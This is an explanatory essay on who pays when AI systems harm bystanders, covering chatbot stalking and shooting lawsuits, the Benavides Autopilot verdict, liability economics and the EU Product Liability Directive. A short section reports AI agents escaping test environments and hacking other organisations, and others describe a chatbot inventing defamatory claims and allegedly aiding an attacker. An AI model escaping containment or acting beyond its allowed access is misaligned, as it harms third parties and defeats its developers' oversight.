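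Much will depend on what OpenAI knew and when. The woman says she gave the company a detailed warning that identified the man by name. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The suit may therefore have given her some protection within days, long before any decision on damages.

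If liability depended only on what a company actually knew, the company could protect itself by reading fewer conversations and ignoring complaints. The words "should have known" are important in her lawyers' argument because they would make a company responsible for warnings it deliberately avoided noticing. It is hard to decide how thoroughly a company with an enormous number of users should have looked.

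### When the maker should pay for what customers do

American courts have generally refused to make manufacturers pay for injuries that customers inflict on others. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) lists attempts to hold manufacturers liable in cases involving guns, outboard motors, violent films, a computer game and the fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bomb. Courts were most reluctant to do so when the customer had been careless or criminal, and most willing when the product had malfunctioned, as when a car's brakes fail. Lawyers for the victims of chatbot users can try to use that exception by arguing that, unlike a gun that fires, a chatbot that helps somebody plan a murder is presumably not working as its maker intended.

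Hay and Spier ask what the rule ought to be if the aim is to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. In their model, the chance of an accident falls when the manufacturer spends more on safety, x, and when the customer takes more care, y. An accident does harm d to a stranger. The law makes the customer pay c of that harm and the manufacturer pay m. If p is the chance of an accident, and leaving aside any injury to the customer:

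- the customer chooses how careful to be by comparing the cost of care, y, with p × c;
- competition sets the price at x + p × m, which covers the manufacturer's safety spending and its expected damages;
- the customer's total cost, including the price, is x + y + p × (c + m).

When customers have enough money to pay for all the harm, the best rule makes them pay all of it and the manufacturer nothing, so that c = d and m = 0. Customers then have every reason to use the product carefully. They also have a reason to buy a product that is safer for strangers, which an unregulated market fails to give them. Making the manufacturer pay part of the harm would only make customers less careful.

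When customers cannot pay for the harm they cause, they buy cheap, unsafe products and use them carelessly. Hay and Spier conclude that the customer should pay as much as possible and the manufacturer should pay the rest, a rule they call residual-manufacturer liability. If the harm is 100 and the customer has 5, the manufacturer pays 95. With only 5 to lose, the customer is still too careless. But the manufacturer now has a reason to make the product safer, and the price reflects the full harm, so people buy less of it.

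Who should pay therefore depends on the AI system. A hospital or large employer that harms outsiders with an AI system can usually pay for the damage, so on this model the outsiders should sue it. A teenager who commits a mass shooting usually has little money and often dies in the attack, so the developer would owe almost all of the damages.

The model's answer for solvent customers assumes that they can see exactly how much the manufacturer has spent on safety, which many buyers of AI systems probably can't. Hay and Spier acknowledge earlier work by Michael Spence showing that holding customers liable works less well when they misjudge the risk. This is a reason to make developers share liability even when their customers are rich. Hay and Spier also note that a rich customer who is unlikely to be held responsible, perhaps because the harm is hard to attribute, behaves much like a poor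 one. An employer may be unlikely to be held responsible, for example, if rejected applicants never learn why they failed.

#### When most customers are harmless

The argument for making the manufacturer cover the shortfall is weaker when a few customers do all the harm. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other one does $300 of harm with it and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages, and the manufacturer can't tell them apart.

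If the manufacturer had to cover the harm, it would need to add $3 to every sale, raising the price to $13. The harmless customers would leave, because that is one cent more than they are willing to pay. The manufacturer would then have to charge the one remaining customer $310.

| Rule | Price | Who buys | Benefit minus all costs, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the customer is liable | $10 | Everyone | $296.02 |
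| The manufacturer covers the shortfall | $310 | The harmful customer | $0.01 |

In this example, liability drives out every customer except the harmful one. Hay and Spier chose the numbers to make this danger vivid, and small changes remove it. If the harmless customers valued the product at $13.01, they would all stay, and the rule would compensate the victims at no loss to society. The calculation also counts the harmful customer's $310.01 as a benefit, which is hard to accept if that customer is planning a murder. Hay and Spier recognise that some people would leave such gains out.

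The more important assumption in the example is that the manufacturer can do nothing to prevent the harm. Suppose instead that a filter costing $1 per unit would prevent it. A manufacturer that had to cover the damages its customers can't pay would install the filter, because $1 is less than the $3 per unit it would otherwise expect to pay. The price would be $11, everyone would still buy, and $100 of spending would prevent $300 of harm. A manufacturer that faced no liability would not install the filter, because customers who can't pay damages have no reason to want it.

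A company that runs a chatbot can do still better, because it keeps control of the product after the sale. Hay and Spier assume that a manufacturer has little control over what customers do with its product. This is true of guns and fertiliser, and largely true of an AI model that anyone can download and run. But a company that hosts a chatbot on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and ban the people who make them. It can target the few harmful customers without changing the price for the rest. Hay and Spier's economic argument for liability is therefore stronger for hosted chatbots than for the guns they mainly had in mind.

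Differences in wealth create a similar problem. If rich and poor customers buy the same product, the rich customers pay through the price for harm that the poor ones do, and some of them may stop buying it. Hay and Spier think that either of the obvious alternatives, a tax on the product or compulsory insurance for its users, could reduce use to the right level, but that neither would by itself make users more careful or products safer.

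### Where the lawsuits over killings stand

By early September 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than 50 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users or the people around them, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Most of the suits arose from one attack in February 2026, when 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and brother first, then others at the local secondary school. Families of the victims filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed another 30 in September.

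The plaintiffs have better evidence than most that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and she opened another. According to Harrison Dupré, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered warning the police about her descriptions of violence, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

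The plaintiffs make separate claims about OpenAI's failure to alert the police and its chatbot's behaviour. The first claim is negligence, which raises the question of whether OpenAI had a duty to protect strangers from its user. The second is that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack by giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". That claim doesn't depend on a duty to report her, but it usually requires proof that the defendant knew it was helping with a wrongful act. It is unclear whose knowledge would count when software wrote the replies. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the September suits also accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety.

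British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for those suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, schools, mental-health treatment and firearms rules. The choice of court could change how much OpenAI expects to pay, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

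On 3 December, Judge Jaqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that they are due to become public on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT answered a person who had said she was a minor with mental-health problems. The order supports Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that lawsuits bring out facts that regulators and journalists can use, though journalists had already published some of these conversations. It also adds to the pressure on OpenAI, regardless of the outcome of the claims for damages.

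A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment's protection of free speech as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a court treated ChatGPT's answers as protected speech, a victim could lose even after proving that the crime was foreseeable. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation. A state can bring such a case when victims can't afford to, and it doesn't need any individual victim to have a strong claim.

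The suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son are also still at an early stage. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case about the son's suicide while the state court dealt with the case about his mother's death. Daily Journal reports that the judge refused in April 2026 because he doubted the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty.

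### False statements about strangers

An AI system can injure a stranger without a criminal's involvement by telling an innocent user something false about that stranger. Defamation law fits these cases in one respect, because its typical plaintiff has always been someone outside the conversation. The mayor of an Australian town considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT invented a claim about him, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

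Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the answer, and the judge also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT can be wrong, although Walters had never agreed to them. A company's terms can't waive a stranger's claim, but its warnings to customers can weaken that claim by making readers less likely to take a false statement as fact.

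That defence should be weaker when the statement reaches people without the warning. If an AI sales agent emails a lie about a rival to a potential client, as in Ball's example, the client may have seen no warning and may have good reason to believe the message. In the stalking case, a user allegedly spread the false reports on purpose. He is the obvious person to sue for defamation, and OpenAI's liability depends on whether it should have cut off his access. People shown in AI-generated fake images face a similar choice between suing the user and suing the developer.

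### When an AI agent breaks in by itself

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to an October report by The Next Web.

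In an American court, the owners of those systems would avoid some of the problems that face the families in Tumbler Ridge. No user committed a crime that a court could treat as the legal cause of the harm instead of the developer's carelessness, and a developer that tests agents in a closed environment could not easily argue that an escape was unforeseeable. Strict product liability would probably not help the owners, because a developer that is still testing an agent has not sold it to anyone, and Maryland's rule requires that the product was defective when it left the seller's control. The owners would have to rely mainly on negligence law, which might not cover the money a company spent investigating and repairing a break-in if it suffered no physical damage.

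## Proving that the system caused the harm

A bystander with a legal claim still has to prove it. Under negligence or product liability, they usually have to show that they suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that the carelessness or defect caused the damage. A civil court has to find each of these more likely than not.

The damage is often easy to prove. It is harder to prove what happened inside the system and what would have happened otherwise. A rejected job applicant may have to show that the software misjudged her and that she would have had a real chance of the job if it hadn't. A fraud victim has to show that the thief would have failed without the AI's help.

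Customers start with some of the evidence. The family of a dead chatbot user can often open his account and read the conversations. A car's owner can tell the insurer to preserve the wreck. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises Tesla owners to do this after a serious crash, because the insurer will otherwise probably write the car off before anyone knows what happened. An injured pedestrian has no say over what happens to someone else's wreck. Bystanders generally have no account, logs or contract entitling them to information, and many don't know that AI was involved.

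American courts can make a company hand over evidence, a process called discovery. The woman in the stalking case got her ex-boyfriend's chat logs through a court order. But discovery normally begins only after a victim has filed a suit with a plausible account of what went wrong, so victims need a fair idea of what the evidence will show before they can see it.

Ramakrishnan proposes that victims should have to prove less. If a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Product liability law already has a similar rule for malfunctions. The change would help a company if an AI agent broke into its computers, because the break-in itself would count as evidence, but it would not help a victim who never learns that an agent was responsible.

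### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

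Benavides Leon and Angulo were both bystanders. McGee settled the claims against him. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. To show that Autopilot was defective, the plaintiffs needed to know what the car had detected and how it had responded.

#### The missing data

The car had recorded this. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that it sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An engineer on the Autopilot team later testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy too.

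About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the memory. Within minutes he found the snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it.

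The hacker turned the data into a video, which showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances are roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also argued that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away. They said the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

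The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by ruling in their favour, or at least by treating the defect as proved. Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data but saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything. The plaintiffs also had the data by then, three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what the search for the snapshot had cost them.

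That order removes much of the financial loss when a search succeeds, but it does not help a victim who gives up. Tesla's opponents nearly gave up. They were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they made their last attempt to find it. They needed police who had kept the parts, a specialist who could read them, and lawyers willing to spend years on the case. Few lawyers would have done this for a less serious injury, such as a broken leg. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

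Despite Bloom's finding, such failures aren't always innocent. In a separate Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 court orders to hand over test records. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company had finally produced 123,000 pages of test records and related material in July 2025.

#### The verdict and the appeal

The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who was responsible for controlling the car under both the law and the owner's manual.

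In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the total harm at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla had refused. The plaintiffs say they also turned down "a lot of money" that Tesla offered for a confidential settlement, because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

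Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July.

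The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected any of the three missing features, least of all while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. That argument relies on the consumer-expectations test, which does not consider the couple beside the Tahoe. Florida also lets plaintiffs show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. On that test, the Chamber argues more convincingly that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

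### What the split of fault means for victims

If McGee had been the one injured, the same findings would have left him with nothing in most states, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. American states reduce the damages of plaintiffs who are partly to blame for their own injuries, and courts in most states award nothing to plaintiffs who are mostly to blame. A few states allow a driver who is 67% responsible to recover 33% of their damages. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were drivers, so Tesla could usually rely on this defence.

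Benavides Leon and Angulo were not to blame, so nothing barred their claim. At this stage, unusually, a bystander is in a better position than a customer, because the company can't defeat a bystander's claim by showing that its customer was mostly at fault.

A manufacturer found liable can still pay less than the full compensation. Tesla owed only its third, and the other $86 million or so was the share of the driver, McGee. Few drivers have that much money or insurance, and under Florida's rule the victims bear the shortfall. Some states make each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. Hay and Spier's residual-manufacturer rule would have made Tesla cover whatever McGee couldn't pay. The punitive damages more than made up for the shortfall in this case, but most plaintiffs don't receive any.

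### The suits that followed

In 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, hit her at high speed and killed her. Federal safety regulators are investigating whether glare, dust or fog can prevent Tesla's cameras from detecting hazards. Tesla had settled a suit over her death by the start of July 2026, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that neither side disclosed the terms.

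*Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports another settlement in early September. This settlement is also confidential. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, a Tesla customer, died when his Model S hit a parked fire truck in California. His family argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to trust Autopilot too much. A judge had found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

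A third case has just begun. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into the house where Martha Avila, 76, was standing in the front room. She died in hospital, and her family sued Tesla and the driver four days after the crash. By then Tesla's head of AI had posted that the driver had overridden the self-driving system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph. The family's lawyer told ABC News that Tesla clearly had the crash data and the family didn't (*Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026).

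The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, has since confirmed that the driver fully pressed the accelerator and overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This seriously weakens the family's case against Tesla but may not defeat it, since McGee was also pressing the accelerator and the jury still gave Tesla a third of the blame. The case also shows why it helps to have an investigator who can get the data without suing anyone. No one does this for people harmed by hiring software or chatbots.

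#### What confidential settlements hide

A settlement gets money to a victim sooner and more cheaply than a trial, and a grieving family may want privacy. But if the settlement is confidential, later victims don't get to see the evidence the first victim gathered or learn what a similar claim is worth.

Suppose ten more people will have $6 million claims against the same company. Each has a 20% chance of winning without the first victim's evidence and a 50% chance with it. Keeping the evidence secret saves the company an expected $18 million, so it could pay the first victim an extra $8 million for silence and still be $10 million better off. The first victim gains, the other ten lose, and the company has less reason to make its product safer.

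The loss may be smaller in practice, because later victims can get the same documents through discovery if they know what to ask for. Florida also refuses to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard, although a company can usually keep the amount it paid secret.

A large settlement can make the company that pays it more careful even if it stays secret, but competitors learn much less from it. The Benavides trial, by contrast, produced a public verdict and hours of testimony about how Tesla defends itself. Within weeks, shareholders had cited the verdict in their own suit, and lawyers in other Autopilot cases said it gave them hope. One of them, Don Slavik, thought it would take more verdicts to change Tesla's behaviour. Tesla said in April 2026 that it had changed the cameras on older cars to deal with poor visibility, but it was facing both a federal investigation and lawsuits at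 the time, so it is hard to know which of them influenced the change.

### How few injured people claim

Most victims never reach a settlement. For *Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (1991), Deborah Hensler and colleagues surveyed about 26,000 households for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They asked people who had recently had an accident whether they had tried to get money from whoever might be responsible. About 10% had made a liability claim, and about 2% had filed a lawsuit. The share who claimed was about 44% for road accidents, 7% for accidents at work and 3% for other accidents.

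Many of those accidents were nobody else's fault, so some people who didn't claim had no grounds to. Studies of hospitals avoid this problem because doctors can judge from the records whether negligence caused a patient's injury. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, compared about 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals in 1984 with the state's register of malpractice claims. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent treatment, of whom only eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that about 1.5% of such patients had claimed. A later study in Utah and Colorado found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue.

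These studies are decades old, and none is about AI. They also count victims rather than money, and badly injured people are more likely to claim, so the share of total harm that leads to a claim should be higher than the share of victims who make one. On the other hand, patients know which hospital treated them, and the road accident victims could usually see who had hit them. Someone harmed from a distance by an AI system may not know who or what caused the harm.

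In Shavell's example, the firm takes moderate care only if it expects to pay more than 60 for every 100 of harm under strict liability, or more than 20 under negligence. Claims over defective designs, like those against Tesla, are usually closer to negligence, because a company with a reasonably safe design owes nothing. The table below shows how often victims would have to win for the firm's expected payment to reach each threshold, under four rules for damages.

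| Damages when a victim wins | Firm pays per 100 of harm | Wins needed to reach 60 | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 33% share, no punitive damages | 33 | Impossible | 61% |
| The whole harm, no punitive damages | 100 | 60% | 20% |
| A 33% share, plus punitive damages of three times that | 132 | 45% | 15% |
| The Benavides award | 188 | 32% | 11% |

If 44% of victims claimed and all of them won, a firm that paid only its one-third share would expect to pay about 15, which is below both thresholds. With damages on the scale of the Benavides award, it would expect to pay about 83, which is above both. If only 3% claimed, it would expect to pay less than 6 even with damages on that scale. So if most similar victims recover nothing, the $200 million looks less excessive as a deterrent than it does when compared with the compensation for a single crash. It would be excessive if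 they usually settled for close to their full losses, but outsiders can't tell whether they do because the settlements are secret.

### How Europe makes proof easier

The European Union has tried to help victims prove their case rather than award them punitive damages. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, while products already on sale stay under the old rules. If a national parliament is late, victims generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and would have to rely on judges to interpret the older national law in line with it.

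The EU's product liability directive lets any individual harmed by a defective product claim compensation, whether or not they bought it, although the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the rules as a way for consumers to claim. The directive also judges a product by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, which suits bystanders better than an American test based on what buyers expect.

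The victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless, and a company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own brand can be liable as if it had made it. But the directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and physical injury, and psychological harm that a doctor would recognise;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work.

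It doesn't cover purely financial loss, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, nor does it cover discrimination or invasions of privacy on their own. A pedestrian or a murder victim's family could therefore use it. A rejected job applicant usually couldn't, and neither could a hacked company, because only human beings can claim under it.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. This is a considerable change, because most European legal systems give plaintiffs nothing as broad as American discovery.

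The directive also tells courts to presume some things in the victim's favour unless the company proves otherwise. A court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once a victim has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume whichever the victim shows is likely.

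In Benavides, Judge Bloom declined to treat the defect as proved, partly because she found no bad faith. The directive's first presumption doesn't mention bad faith, so it could also apply to a company that loses its data through carelessness. But the company could still try to rebut the presumption, whereas the plaintiffs in Benavides had asked Bloom to bar Tesla from disputing the defect at all.

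The directive also says that a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. A European court that found Autopilot defective would hold Tesla responsible for the whole $129 million of harm, and leave Tesla to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would owe much less than the American jury awarded. The second row of the table covers this situation. Victims there have to win 60% of cases to reach the higher threshold and 20% to reach the lower one. Whether they win that many depends on how many come forward, and disclosure helps only people who already suspect that an AI system harmed them.

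#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault and could have helped victims whose losses the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

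Supporters of the withdrawn proposal want it back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. In a debate that October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, notes that parts of that act are not yet in force. The act also mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, so it doesn't by itself give a rejected applicant a way to prove a claim for damages. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well, which would matter to organisations hacked by an agent that isn't yet on the market.

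### Whether lawsuits discourage companies from looking for danger

A company can disclose only what it has recorded. Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of lawsuits will discourage AI developers from investigating risks and telling others about them. This would be especially harmful in AI because the risks are new and poorly understood, and society depends heavily on developers to discover them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability by itself is "in certain respects perverse", and that a government body or neutral experts should make sure developers investigate properly.

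The best reply is that this depends on the liability rule. Suppose a test costs a developer 1, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that will do 100 of harm to strangers. The test would reveal the flaw, which the developer could then fix for 20. Without the test, the expected harm is 10. Testing, and fixing the flaw if there is one, costs 3 on average, so the developer ought to test.

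If a negligence rule holds a developer liable only for dangers it knew about, a developer that doesn't test pays nothing, so it stays ignorant. If courts also treat a failure to test as careless, the developer has a reason to test, but only for things a court would think to ask about. Under strict liability, the developer is liable whether or not it knew of the danger. If it expects to pay for all the harm, it compares 10 with 3 and runs the test.

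Strict liability stops working if victims need the developer's records to prove their claims. If victims would recover only a fifth of the harm, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay 2, which is less than the 3 that testing costs. In this example, victims must recover at least 30% of the harm for testing to be worth its cost. The European presumptions should help, since victims can sometimes use them when the company has no records to disclose.

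Records can also help a company defend itself, as the accelerator data may help Tesla in the Texas case. Companies therefore have a reason to log what their systems did, but less reason to look for dangers that nobody outside has noticed. An internal study of how a chatbot responds to violent users could greatly help the families in Tumbler Ridge while doing little for OpenAI's defence. For research like that, Ramakrishnan's remedy of legally requiring developers to do the work and report the results is more convincing than a change in the liability rule. American carmakers already have a similar duty to report certain crashes to regulators.

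## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A bystander who wins in court can collect only what the defendant has. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this affects the care they take to avoid harm. An injurer with assets of $30,000 who does $100,000 of harm loses $30,000. The injurer would lose the same amount if the harm were $10 million, and so has no financial reason to care about the difference. In another example, an electricity company worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than the $100 million.

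These firms could buy liability insurance, but they have less reason to than richer firms do. If the injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for damages that the victim would otherwise bear.

### How much a firm must own before it takes care

In the care example from Shavell's later book, a firm takes moderate care only if its effective liability is above 60 under strict liability, or above 20 under negligence. If every victim sues and wins, but the firm's assets are worth less than the 100 of harm it might cause, its effective liability equals its assets. It then takes moderate care only if its assets are above those same thresholds. The table gives the firm's expected costs, with a 15% chance of an accident if it takes no care and a 10% chance if it spends 3 on moderate care.

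| Assets | Cost with no care, either rule | Cost with moderate care, strict liability | Cost with moderate care, negligence | The firm takes care under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | Neither rule |
| 30 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | Negligence only |
| 70 | 10.5 | 10 | 3 | Both rules |
| 100 | 15 | 13 | 3 | Both rules |

Negligence gets poorer firms to take care because those that do owe no damages, but bystanders gain less from this than the table suggests. A firm with assets of 30 has a third fewer accidents under negligence than under strict liability, but it pays nothing to the victims of the accidents that still happen. Bystanders' expected loss after compensation therefore falls only from 10.5 to 10.

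The advantage of negligence also depends on whether courts can tell how much care the firm took. If only a third of a careless firm's victims can prove this, the firm expects to lose a third as much, and the threshold triples to 60. If fewer than a fifth can prove it, no firm takes care, however rich.

A lack of assets also compounds the other weaknesses of a lawsuit. Suppose that a firm with assets of 70 has an 80% chance of having to pay after an accident. Its effective liability is 0.8 × 70, or 56, which is below the strict-liability threshold of 60, so it takes no care. With only one of these weaknesses, the firm would still take care, because its effective liability would be 80 if it could pay for the full harm of 100, or 70 if it were certain to have to pay. Policies that look adequate when lawmakers consider them separately can therefore fail in combination.

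#### Two assumptions behind the thresholds

These figures assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average cost, not how much the cost might vary. An owner who dislikes risk might take care even with fewer assets. The figures also assume that spending on care doesn't reduce what the firm has left to pay victims. Shavell made this assumption mainly for convenience, and it fits a driver's attention, which uses up no money, better than a company's safety budget.

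If the firm pays for care out of the same assets that would compensate its victims, the strict-liability threshold in this example falls from 60 to 54, because some of what it spends on care would otherwise have gone to them. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that such a firm may even take more care than it should. They find that this happens only with precautions that make an accident less likely, because a firm that would be ruined anyway has no reason to make the accident smaller.

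Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of going wrong and doing 500 of harm, and a rapid shutdown system would cost 5 and limit the harm to 200. The system would reduce expected harm by 30, so the firm ought to build it. But Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's formula implies that the firm will build it only if its assets exceed 250. A firm with 240 could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it would expect to lose 25 with the system and only 24 without it, because it can't lose more than its assets. This is a serious gap in liability for AI, because limiting the damage from a failure may be easier than preventing every failure.

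### How owners make their firms judgment-proof

So far we have treated the firm's assets as fixed, but its owners can choose how much victims could collect. Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, model an entrepreneur who borrows to finance a business that may hurt bystanders. If the firm goes bankrupt, a lender whose loan is secured on the firm's property gets paid before the victims.

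In the care example, a firm with assets of 100 and no debts takes moderate care under strict liability, at an expected cost of 13. Suppose its owner borrows 70 against those assets and takes the money out of the firm. After an accident, the lender collects 70 and the victim gets the remaining 30. The firm now stops taking care and expects to lose only 4.5, so the owner is 8.5 better off. Bystanders bear an expected 10.5 of uncompensated harm. The lender loses nothing, so it has no reason to object.

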